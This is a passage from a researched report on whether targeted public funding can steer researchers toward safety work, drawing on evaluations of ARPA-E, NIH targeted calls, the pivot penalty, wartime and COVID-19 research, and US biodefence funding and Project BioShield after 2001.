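| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

The gap in papers between ARPA-E and the Office of Science disappeared once the committee's consultant adjusted for ARPA-E's larger and longer awards. The difference in patents is harder to explain away, particularly against EERE, but all three offices have different aims, and an agency whose managers encourage patenting will get more patents. The committee found "no signs that ARPA-E is failing", and thought six years too short for any technology to have transformed the energy industry. It illustrated the difficulty with a programme to develop power transistors from materials other than silicon. The committee admired the choice of projects but noted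 that most of the large manufacturers had not taken part, so there might be nobody to make the transistors if the research succeeded.

### Twenty-five start-ups

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with several counterfactual groups: rejected applicants, start-ups funded by EERE, and other American clean-technology firms of the same age, 1,287 firms in all. ARPA-E does not score applicants in a way that separates those who came close from those who did not, so an exact regression discontinuity was impossible. The researchers instead used the rejected applicants whom the agency had publicly "encouraged", assuming that these had come close to being funded.

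The funded firms filed about twice as many patents as similar firms, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Neither the rejected applicants nor the EERE firms had this advantage, so the difference was not just due to the kind of firm that applies for grants or to receiving public money.

The ARPA-E firms did no better than similar clean-technology firms at raising venture capital, surviving, being bought or listing on a stock exchange. But they did much better than the rejected applicants, who raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of other firms. Perhaps firms that apply to ARPA-E have riskier or more expensive technologies than most, and the award lifted the winners from well below average to average. Or perhaps the managers picked the better firms. More than half of the winners already had venture capital before 2010, against 18 percent of the rejected applicants. Goldstein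 and colleagues adjusted for this but could not adjust for what a manager noticed in a proposal, and they say they cannot separate the two explanations.

The finding of no business advantage is also weak, because it rests on only 25 firms. The estimates are consistent with funded firms raising anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar firms. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the researchers had left out start-ups that grew from university projects. The objection has some merit, because the National Academies committee found that all 20 new companies in its data had come from universities.

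ARPA-E's choice of firms is the most interesting result for steering. Nine of the 25 worked on energy storage, compared with only 6 percent of clean-technology start-ups. EERE, which plans its spending around existing lines of research, funded eight solar firms that year, while ARPA-E funded one. ARPA-E looks for subjects that other funders neglect, and its money went to a different mix of technologies, as it intended. There is some reason to think that private investors would not have filled the gap. Investment firms told government auditors that they generally do not fund unproven technologies, and one company said that it required a return of at least 20 percent a year, which ARPA-E projects would not meet.

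### Crowding out and spillovers

Howell found that, on average, the energy grants did not replace private money. But in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell adds that awards from both the Energy Department and the Air Force seem to have done so at larger firms that win many of them. Goldstein and colleagues cite a similar split in Britain, where small firms spent more of their own money on research after receiving public support and larger firms spent less.

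The European Union copied the American programme in its SME Instrument, which gave grants to small and medium-sized firms. Santoleri and colleagues found that winning a grant increased firms' investment, employment, innovation and chance of survival, and made later private finance more likely. The effect on revenue was less certain. Similar results from the same method on two continents and in many industries are fairly good evidence that early grants to small firms lead to research that would not otherwise happen.

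These comparisons can mislead when a grant also affects rejected applicants. Suppose a winning battery firm uses its money to hire three chemists from the firm that just missed out. The comparison shows an effect of six chemists, although the total number working on batteries hasn't changed. If the losing firm instead learns from the winner's results, the comparison understates the effect because both firms have improved. Howell looked for harm to losing firms in the energy programme and found none, but a large programme in a small field would be more likely to cause it.

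Economists who want to include these wider effects have to compare whole fields or regions. Three of them stand out:

- Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat published a study in 2019 of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Each institute within the NIH has its own budget, so a proposal with a given score may get money from one institute and miss out at another. They used these accidents to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area led to between two and three more patents by private firms.
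- Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence research, which governments tend to make for military reasons and not because an industry is thriving. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, private research there rose by about 5 percent.
- Myers and Lanahan, writing in 2022, studied the same energy grants as Howell. Some American states add their own money to a federal grant, so similar firms receive different amounts. For every patent by a grant winner, other firms and inventors produced about three more, many of them in subjects far from the one that the grant was for.

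All three point toward crowding in, where public money attracts private research. The result from Myers and Lanahan is encouraging for anyone who wants more innovation but awkward for governments trying to steer it. In a field with 10 safety patents and 100 that make the product more powerful, a grant might lead to one safety patent by the winner and three patents by others. If one of those three concerns safety, the field has 12 safety patents and 102 others, and the ratio rises from 0.10 to nearly 0.12. If none does, it has 11 and 103, and the ratio is about 0.107. A comparison of winners and losers would not detect this difference, because the winner's own patent is the same in either case.

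More recent work suggests that the length of support also matters. *The Impact of Federal R&D Contracts on Firms' R&D Productivity* (Knott, Josephson and Lee, 2025) compares American firms that had held federal research contracts with firms that had only commercial customers. Contracts made firms' research more productive, and the effect grew with the number of years under contract but not with the contracts' value. If that holds for safety research, a modest programme that lasts ten years may be better than a large one that lasts three. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, because agencies choose their contractors with some care. Howell's results for repeat winners also point the other way.

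### Patents and safety

None of these evaluations measured safety. Howell's 2019 report uses revenue as a stand-in for commercial use because the department had no data on whether anyone installed the technologies. Patents are an even less direct measure. Goldstein told Federal News Network, an American broadcaster, that the goal of research is to create knowledge and that patents are a proxy for it. They are an especially poor proxy for safety research, because some of its most useful findings are that a design is dangerous, and people don't patent such findings.

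Officials could use this method to measure safety if they planned for it. Three years after a funding decision, a funder of battery research could ask a laboratory to drive nails through cells from firms that had scored just above and just below the cut-off, and count the fires. Rejected firms would have to agree to the tests, perhaps in return for the results. This would work only for harms as common as battery fires.

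Another difficulty is that comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off measures the effect of the last grant. If a government wants to know whether its whole programme made electric cars safer, the effect of funding the eleventh-best proposal instead of stopping at ten is only part of the answer. One firm's design may become the industry standard, and that firm may have been the obvious first choice, far from any cut-off.

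### Why DARPA has no such evaluation

Other agencies copy DARPA, but there is less evidence of this kind about it than about any of them. Fuchs calls large-scale causal evaluation of ARPA agencies "elusive", and much of the difficulty comes from how they work. A DARPA manager can choose teams without asking outside reviewers, so there may be no ranked list and no firm that just missed. Even if an evaluator found a difference, it would be hard to tell whether the money or the manager's supervision had caused it, and with perhaps ten teams in a programme, the samples are small. The National Academies committee that considered a control group for ARPA-E thought building one for a government programme would be "extremely difficult", even though ARPA-E does collect scores.

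It is also unclear what to measure. One of DARPA's aims is to "prevent technological surprise", and patents are a poor measure of whether it has done so. Arati Prabhakar, then the agency's director, told the committee that an agency seeking transformational innovation had no viable metrics for success. That may be true of a single project after three years, but it is less convincing for thousands of projects over 60 years, where at least the speed and breadth of adoption should be measurable.

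*DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (2025), a preliminary paper by Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, is one of the few attempts to use DARPA's spending records. The economists obtained records of payments from 2012 to 2019 through freedom-of-information requests and examined whether managers favour organisations where they once worked or studied. They found that managers do, and that those grantees also produced more patents, citations and defence contracts than others. The same organisations had no such advantage in DARPA projects run by other managers. The economists conclude that managers know things about their former employers that outsiders do not.

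That is evidence of good selection, but it does not establish additionality, because every firm in the comparison received money. A manager who can recognise laboratories that are about to succeed would produce the same pattern even if the grants changed nothing.

In 2026 Johnson, an economist at the University of North Carolina, published another method, which uses open data to trace basic research funded by the Defense Department into later technology. It could show how far DARPA's results spread, but it would still need a comparison with research that DARPA turned down.

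Lotteries could provide a fair comparison between funded and rejected proposals. When a manager considers two proposals equally good and can afford only one, a coin toss could decide between them with almost no loss to the programme, and over 20 years these decisions would build up a respectable sample. Howell observes in the NBER summary that people who run innovation programmes are usually reluctant to experiment on them. DARPA's managers might also object, with some justification, that they seldom find two proposals equally good.

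## How far targeted money moves researchers to new subjects

Comparisons of funded and rejected applicants include only people who chose to apply, so they cannot show how many researchers a funder could attract from other subjects. A government that wants much more research on battery fires, for instance, has to attract chemists who now study something else, and they may want more than an ordinary grant to switch.

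Economists have a good estimate of how far targeted money moves researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but officials also publish targeted calls, known as requests for applications, and reserve money for them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists respond to these calls. The elasticity is the percentage by which scientists change direction when the money on offer rises by 1 percent, and Myers found that it is very small.

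### Measuring the distance to a new subject

Myers first had to know how far each call lay from the past work of everyone who might have applied, about 140,000 scientists. The measure came from the algorithm behind the "related articles" on PubMed, the American government's database of medical papers. It scores two documents by the topics they share:

*similarity of a and b = sum, over all topics, of (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)*

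A topic's weight in a document rises with how often the document mentions it and falls with the share of all documents that mention it. Suppose one document in 100 mentions vaccines and one in 10,000 mentions Zika. If two documents each mention both topics equally often, Zika adds 100 times as much to their score as vaccines do.

The main comparison was between a funding call's stated objectives and the papers a scientist had published before seeing the call. That timing makes the comparison fairly resistant to relabelling.

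The method also works only if the calls did not simply follow scientific fashion. If officials wrote calls on subjects that scientists were already moving into, the estimate would include movement that the money had not caused. NIH staff told Myers that they tried to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning subjects in which the agency had no active grants, and the calls did not appear to target fashionable topics.

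Congress also influences the choice through requests in its spending bills, but officials mix those requests with their own priorities. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens". The call also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses, so a bacteriologist could have applied without studying Zika.

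### The price of a small step

Myers modelled a scientist's decision to apply, in simplified form, as:

*Pr(apply) = α + σS + φP + δN + ε*

- S is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work.
- P is the purse, the total money that the call reserves.
- N is the number of rivals the scientist expects.
- σ, φ and δ measure how strongly each of these affects the decision, α is a baseline and ε is everything else.

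A large purse attracts more applicants, and the prospect of more rivals puts some scientists off. Myers couldn't observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he estimated the number in two stages. The first stage predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and purse size. For each scientist, he then added up everyone else's chances to get the number of rivals a well-informed scientist would expect, and included that number in the second-stage equation.

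In one version of the estimate, correcting the model to include rivals raises the effect of a purse one standard deviation larger from 2.4 to 4.1 extra applications per 10,000 scientists. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The average call drew about 5.5 applications per 10,000. A call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work brings 17.5 more, about four times the effect of the larger purse. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, being among the closest 1 percent of scientists to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

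These estimates imply that scientists value a next project one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold increase in their expected grant funding. An early draft put the difference at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, but the published appendix still gives the fourfold increase. The two figures are reasonably consistent, because the average award was about $400,000 in its first year, including overheads, and a fourfold increase would add $1.2 million. *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), a set of lecture slides, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding changes a scientist's direction by about 1 percent.

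One standard deviation is a modest move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals. An average one would be testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. Moving from the dengue project to the simian virus project takes a fourfold increase, yet most people outside virology would not call it a change of subject.

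Changing subjects can require new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have specialised knowledge that is less useful in a new subject, and they care what they work on. Competition from established researchers can keep newcomers out. Two studies that Myers cites, both led by Azoulay, found that scientists from neighbouring fields moved into a field after journals retracted papers in it or after a prominent scientist in it died young. They moved because a barrier had fallen, without a targeted call for proposals.

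Targeted awards were about 9 percent larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, and about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Applicants to targeted calls were also more likely to win. If changing subject took no effort, more scientists would have applied to these calls until the added competition removed both advantages. Some of the money in a targeted call therefore compensates scientists for changing subject, and some goes to people who would have done the work for less.

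### Whether the targeted work was any good

Targeted grants might still be a poor use of money if scientists who change subject do worse work. Myers tested this with 29,488 open applications and 4,949 targeted ones, using each application's distance from the funding line to isolate the effect of the grant. Winners of targeted grants published at least as many papers as winners of open grants. Both kinds of grant led scientists to publish in journals whose average standing was about 7 percent higher, with no detectable difference between the two.

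In the published version, Myers concludes that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the grants' extra cost. In the 2018 draft, Myers was more cautious, describing the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar". Applicants' past records do little to explain the higher productivity. Applicants to targeted calls had published an average of 17.3 papers as first or last author, against 17.5 for open applicants. Afterwards, targeted applicants published 10.3 and open applicants 9.0. Targeted projects were also more likely to study people (60 percent against 38 percent). Myers adjusted for such differences, but some of the productivity gap could still come from the kind of research rather than the researchers.

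The versions also differ on whether scientists stayed in the new subject. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) summarised the draft as finding that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. In the 2024 slides, Myers describes the changes of direction as persistent. The later account deserves more weight. Its analysis followed scientists' publications for five years after the funding decision, but many NIH grants last about four years, so it shows little about what happens long after the money stops.

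### The pivot penalty

Scientists who answer a targeted call have mostly moved a short way. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which Hill and co-authors published in Nature in 2025, examines moves of every size, using millions of papers and patents from the past five decades. It measures distance by the journals that researchers cite, on the assumption that people who change subject start reading different journals:

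*pivot = 1 − cosine similarity between the journals cited in the new paper and those cited in earlier papers*

The pivot is 0 if a researcher's new paper cites the same mix of journals as their earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. Suppose a chemist's earlier papers cited one battery journal 40 times and a general chemistry journal 30 times. The new paper cites the chemistry journal 30 times and a fire-safety journal 40 times. The cosine similarity is (30 × 30)/(50 × 50), or 0.36, so the pivot is 1 − 0.36, or 0.64.

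Hill and co-authors then counted hits, the papers among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year. About 7 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2 percent of those with the largest. This gap appears in nearly every field, at every career stage and in patents as well as papers, and it has grown over time.

Researchers whose work is going badly may be the most likely to try something new, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm. The study therefore looks at researchers who moved because of outside events. Some had built on a paper that a journal later retracted, and others turned to COVID-19 in 2020. The penalty appeared in both groups. COVID-19 papers attracted unusually many citations overall, but they did worse when their authors had moved further from their earlier subjects.

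In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data and the breadth of the method but thought the study had neglected the possible benefits of pivoting. They also suggested other explanations for the pivot penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

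The timing objection seems important for safety research. A newcomer's weak first paper in a subject may lead to a good fifth one, but the penalty is measured on the first. Citations, like patents, are a poor measure of safety research. Even so, the finding makes it risky to assume that a funder can recruit researchers from distant subjects and have them work at full productivity. It does not contradict Myers, because scientists chose whether to answer the NIH's calls, and those who did were mostly close to the subject already, where the penalty is small.

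### Wartime research contracts

During World War II and the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers moved to new subjects in numbers that ordinary grants have never achieved. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) examines both episodes.

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development gave universities and firms contracts for work on radar, explosives, medicine and many other subjects. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat linked these contracts to the resulting patents. They then compared, before and after the war, places and technologies in which the office had funded a large share of wartime invention with those in which it had funded little.

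The heavily funded clusters pulled ahead after the war and were still ahead in the 1970s, and they gained high-technology firms and jobs. Gross and Sampat attribute this largely to agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled people to do better near others in the same line of work. Local growth could have come at the expense of other places, but they also found that American invention as a whole shifted permanently toward the technologies the office had funded.

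The wartime evidence of steering is stronger than anything in the NIH data. But officials in a hurry gave contracts to the strongest laboratories, some of which might have pulled ahead without a war. Comparing trends before and after the war deals with part of this problem, but it cannot rule out that the subjects the military chose, such as electronics, were about to grow quickly anyway.

Besides funding research through contracts, the office's medical committee set priorities with the military, shared findings between teams, and paid for clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, according to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a history of American medical research funding. The results included mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments and blood substitutes. Ordinary research grants leave most of these steps to others.

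The medical part of the programme is a poor test of whether researchers stay in a new subject after funding falls, because the funding hardly fell. When the war ended, the NIH took over 46 of the committee's contracts, which became the start of its grants programme. The NIH's budget rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965. James Shannon, who led the wartime malaria programme, later ran the agency. So a medical researcher who moved in 1942 could stay in the new subject for a whole career on public money.

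But the new agency gave up wartime control of research. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the first NIH grants, promised scientists freedom from federal control and recalled that during the war "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed". Many scientists had resented the control, and some useful basic research had stopped so they could meet military needs. A count of wartime patents does not include this displaced research.

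### The COVID-19 surge

*What Drives Innovation* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2021) used clinical trials to measure the surge in COVID-19 research. Drug companies normally run more trials on diseases with bigger markets. The elasticity is about one half, so a disease with a market four times as large has about twice as many trials. COVID-19 had 7 to 20 times as many trials as this pattern predicts.

The surge in COVID-19 trials displaced trials for other diseases only to a limited extent, and the total number of new trials rose by 38 percent in 2020. Public research institutions ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials and were 10 percentage points more likely than private firms to run one. Agarwal and Gaulé conclude that governments and public bodies were a key driver of the surge, and that a large market alone does not explain it.

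The number of trials is a rough measure of useful research, because a hundred small trials of the same drug can be less conclusive than one large one. It also misses some of the research that COVID-19 work displaced. If a hospital doctor spent 2020 on a COVID-19 trial instead of writing up a cancer study, the number of new cancer trials that year would not fall. A figure for 2020 also cannot show whether researchers stayed with infectious disease after the emergency.

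### Why emergencies move more people

Emergency funding was much larger than the NIH's ordinary calls. Its scale may have made it easier for researchers to move, as well as paying for the move. A virologist who changes subject alone loses collaborators and shared equipment, but keeps most of them if the whole department moves too. Myers warns that the estimates apply to targeted calls on the scale the NIH used at the time, so they may exaggerate how much a very large programme would have to pay per person.

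Researchers also had reasons other than money to change subjects. In 1942 and 2020 they knew why the work was urgent, and many would probably have joined in for ordinary pay. Agarwal and Gaulé include non-monetary incentives among the drivers of innovation that deserve more attention. By contrast, NIH staff used targeted calls to fund subjects that scientists had passed over.

Scientists and firms could also count on a buyer for whatever worked, which is rarely true of ordinary funding calls. The military wanted penicillin and malaria drugs and helped choose the research, and in 2020 governments were desperate for vaccines and treatments.

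Finally, the surges were fast partly because other people had already done the slow research, often without knowing what it would be used for. Bush stressed that many of the great wartime advances relied on basic research from before the war. In 2020 doctors could test drugs that pharmacies already stocked, and vaccine makers could draw on years of publicly funded work on mRNA.

Two emergencies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but some are easier to reproduce than others. A government can decide to spend more and to buy the results. It can have ideas ready only if it started funding them years earlier. Much safety research deals with hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, and a government cannot create a sense of emergency about those.

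### Recruiting for a small field

A small safety field soon runs out of researchers whose current work is close enough for them to switch cheaply. Suppose a ministry has $40 million a year and wants 100 researchers working on a neglected hazard, at an ordinary grant of $400,000 each. Only 40 scientists are close enough to accept that sum, and the next group, one standard deviation further away, wants four times as much. Funding the first 40 leaves $24 million, enough for 15 more, for a total of 55. If the ministry cannot tell who would accept less and offers everyone $1.6 million, it gets 25.

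These figures are only illustrative, but they show why doubling a small field's budget may not double its staff. They also suggest that accepting more proposals could be cheaper than offering larger grants. Myers's fourfold increase is in expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting one. ACSH puts the chance of winning a targeted NIH grant at about one in five, so a funder that accepted four proposals in five could quadruple expected funding without making any grant larger. It would have to accept some weak proposals, though perhaps not many more than a large premium would attract.

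Funders could also target students, who have little to give up because they have not yet chosen a subject. Targeted calls do not automatically reach newcomers. Among the NIH applicants, 20 percent of those answering targeted calls were new investigators, compared with 26 percent in open competitions. Fellowships for doctoral students would reach people earlier, but the funder would have to wait several years for results and keep grants available for the students when they graduate, or many would take their training elsewhere.

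The gain to safety also depends on whether the researchers the funding attracts leave capability work or other safety projects. A funder could ask applicants what they would have worked on otherwise, though applicants have an incentive to give the answer that helps their application.

The difficulty of changing subjects has one advantage, which Myers draws from a model by Acemoglu. In the model, scientists divide their time between a technology that people will buy today and one that may become valuable later. They neglect the second because a rival may overtake their work and take the reward before anyone wants it. Society would benefit from more effort on it, since the rival's success would still build on theirs. Scientists who stay in an unfashionable subject, because they are stuck or because they love it, partly correct this neglect. For a field whose hazard has not yet appeared, employing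 a few such specialists for 20 years could be worth more than a large call for proposals after the first accident, when many researchers will want to join but few will have the expertise.

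## Biosecurity funding since 2001: before-and-after studies and funding traces

In the autumn of 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people caught the disease and five died. Congress responded by giving biodefence (protection against biological weapons), then a small field, far more money than the targeted calls that Myers studied had offered. The biodefence budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, rose about fortyfold, from $42 million in 2001 to $1,658 million in 2005. An analyst at the University of Pittsburgh estimated that civilian biodefence spending across the government rose from $414 million to about $7.6 billion over the same period.

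Two kinds of study provide evidence about the effects of this funding. Before-and-after studies compare a field before and after a policy change. Funding traces start from a finished product, such as a vaccine, and look for public funding that contributed to its development.

### A shift in microbiology

By early 2005 many microbiologists thought biodefence funding had distorted their field. In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, who was then the NIH's director, Altman, Bassler and colleagues counted the grants NIAID had made. The number that mentioned microbes on the government's priority list of possible weapons rose from 33 between 1996 and 2000 to 497 between 2001 and January 2005. Over the same periods, grants on other model microbes, the well-understood species that biologists use to learn how bacteria work, fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes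 fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457.

More than 750 scientists signed the letter, complaining of "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other work. *NIH scientists criticize agency* (Miller) reports that 77 NIH staff scientists then joined the protest.

Two weeks later, officials objected in NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that the critics had compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months. They said the critics had covered only four of the panels that reviewed grants on bacterial physiology, when there were 21 such panels in 2000 and 30 in 2004. They added that the critics had searched grant summaries, where the word "plague" also appears in projects that don't study the plague bacterium.

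After adjusting for the unequal periods, the number of grants per year fell by about 32 percent for model microbes and about 16 percent for other disease-causing microbes. The panels are a more serious problem, because the critics' count would have missed a scientist whose application went to a new panel, even if that scientist lost no money.

According to NIAID's figures for all its research project grants, biodefence grants rose from 82 in 2000 to 887 in 2005, or from under 3 percent of the total to 21 percent. Other grants rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to 3,280 in 2005. The institute's budget for everything except biodefence grew by 52 percent between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the NIH's, so there is little sign that biodefence took money from the rest. But the average cost of a non-biodefence grant rose by about 35 percent, so 40 percent more money paid for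 under 4 percent more grants. This may be why so many microbiologists felt short of money while budgets were rising.

NIAID acknowledged that some of the growth in biodefence was relabelling. Before biodefence got its own budget in 2003, general microbiology funds paid for research on anthrax and plague. The new budget took over such projects, which freed general funds for other microbes. The biodefence label also covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and Salmonella, so a scientist who studied Salmonella in 2000 could be a biodefence researcher in 2004 without changing subject. This helps to explain how the field grew so fast even though Myers found researchers so reluctant to change subject.

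NIAID's claim that biodefence "did not and will not divert resources" was too strong. Its director, Anthony Fauci, diverted $233 million from existing grants to secure a new anthrax vaccine, as the White House budget office had directed. NIAID also did not deny that researchers were leaving other subjects. It replied that fields change and that biodefence work overlaps with work on those subjects, and none of its figures tracked individual scientists.

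NIAID's best argument was that the government had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion added in 2003 and would otherwise have given it to another agency, perhaps the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, so other NIH research would not have received it. This is a fair answer to the charge of displacement, but it also implies that much of the biodefence research would have gone ahead in other laboratories without the NIH. On this account, the NIH's contribution was to involve university microbiologists.

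### Papers per million dollars

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of what researchers had produced with the biosecurity funding. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold. They compared these counts with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their averages, from which the cost per paper can be calculated.

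| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The cost per paper rose to 5.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and 2.3 times for Ebola. It also rose to 1.5 times its earlier level for *Klebsiella*, presumably for reasons that affected all of microbiology. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure to adjust for this leaves a cost per paper of about 3.7 times the earlier level for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

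The field grew, but funding evidently attracted researchers more easily than it kept them. The number of papers per year rose markedly, new authors arrived, and more institutions took part, although many people had expected a few large laboratories to dominate. Authors also left the field faster than they had before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

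Casman blamed the security rules for the rising cost. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, an article in The Scientist, that some researchers told Casman paperwork had doubled the time their work took and research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said clearance to enter a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter a laboratory one level below, where they trained.

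It is also possible that the money grew faster than the field could use it. Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, so a sudden increase in funding makes any field look inefficient for a while. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and publishes 100 papers a year, each three years after its grant. If the budget jumps to $40 million, the field still publishes 100 papers a year for the next three years. The ratio falls from 10 papers per million dollars to 2.5, although no paper costs more.

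Morse points out that the study did not allow for the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Much of the new money was not meant to produce papers. Research project grants took only $484 million of NIAID's $1,658 million biodefence budget for 2005, and the institute was also paying for product development and new laboratories.

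The early cost of $59,000 per anthrax paper also looks suspiciously low, given that NIAID's average non-biodefence grant in 2000 was about $367,000. Grants not classified as anthrax research may have paid for many of the early papers. If so, part of the apparent rise in cost came from better labelling once biodefence had its own budget. NIAID warned in 2005 that CRISP, one of the two databases that Dias and co-authors used, was not designed to compare funding between subjects.

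A comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money, because both arrived at about the same time and for the same pathogens. Other comparisons could. *Salmonella* received a great deal of biodefence money but is not a select agent, so its papers per dollar would show the effect of money alone. Several crop diseases came under the rules and probably received much less of the new money, so they would show the effect of the rules.

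Morse thinks the financial effect of the rules needs further analysis. He is not neutral, since he co-chaired the committee that designed the first version in 1996, but the objections are sound. The rules do cost money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and *Trimming tiers*, a more recent paper, argues that listing a pathogen still raises costs and discourages research on it. In another survey, though, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. If the rules make theft less likely, the extra cost partly pays for safety, a benefit that a count of papers doesn't measure.

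### A promise to buy

A new anthrax vaccine has almost no private customers, so Congress also tried to encourage development by creating government demand. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 allowed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to buy vaccines and treatments for a national stockpile. In November 2004, HHS awarded the first contract to VaxGen, a small biotechnology firm. It was worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses, or $11.70 a dose, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

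HHS cancelled the contract two years later. CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reports that the vaccine was unstable and that VaxGen had therefore missed the deadline for starting a trial. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) traces the failure to the contract. Officials signed it while the vaccine was still at an early stage and demanded 25 million doses within two years, which even a large manufacturer could not realistically have delivered. VaxGen accepted these terms even though it lacked in-house technical expertise and had few ways to raise more money. Neither side knew at the outset what evidence regulators would want before allowing emergency use.

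The early contracts made this worse because their prices were fixed. Gary Disbrow, who directs the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), explains in *Twenty Years of Project BioShield* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, that the government guaranteed a purchase if the product worked, and the firm bore all the risk that it might not. Firms that ran into trouble could not raise private money to fix it, and large drug companies stayed away. Congress created BARDA to solve this problem, and President Bush signed the law on the day HHS cancelled the VaxGen contract. BARDA pays for the expensive late stages of development, and BioShield buys the product once there is enough evidence that it works.

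The combination has produced much more than the purchase promise did alone. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* counts 11 new products in the stockpile about a decade after the Act. The figure given at the 2024 event was 27, from 37 programmes. ASPR, the part of HHS that includes BARDA, reports in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that all of BARDA's investments together had led to 110 regulatory approvals, licences and clearances by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024.

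Much of this would probably not have happened without government money, because hardly anyone else buys treatments for smallpox or inhaled anthrax. This is less true of some products. ASPR's list includes Leukine and Neulasta, which doctors already gave to cancer patients, so public money added a stockpile for radiation emergencies rather than a new drug.

It is harder to say whether the stockpile has reduced harm, because nobody has carried out the large attack it is meant for. Its clearest benefit so far came in a natural outbreak, when health officials used Jynneos, a stockpiled smallpox vaccine, against mpox. Supplies still ran short because the manufacturer had built only enough capacity for the American order. An Ebola vaccine did better because BARDA, the manufacturer Merck and the international vaccine alliance Gavi also set up a global stockpile.

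This kind of demand pull requires continued spending after the product exists. GAO warned in 2007 that anthrax vaccine in the stockpile would start to expire the next year, at a cost of over $100 million a year. HHS and the Pentagon agreed in 2008 to manage their stocks together so that soldiers would use the older doses first. In July 2026 ASPR estimated that protecting the country would cost $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, $33.5 billion more than current funding would provide. These are the agency's estimates of need and ignore competing claims on the budget. But the stockpile is due to take on as many as 11 more products from BioShield by 2029, and ASPR warns that some products without commercial buyers may disappear if it cannot afford them. The economic model of safety add-ons predicted this dependence, because in it no private market grows up to replace the subsidy.

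In 2012 HHS set up three manufacturing centres to produce vaccines and drugs quickly in an emergency. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the centres received too little regular work to learn large-scale production. When COVID-19 came, they struggled with quality control, and contamination eventually shut one of them. HHS has since replaced the programme with a partnership in which firms compete for work under more flexible contracts.

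### The money behind mRNA vaccines

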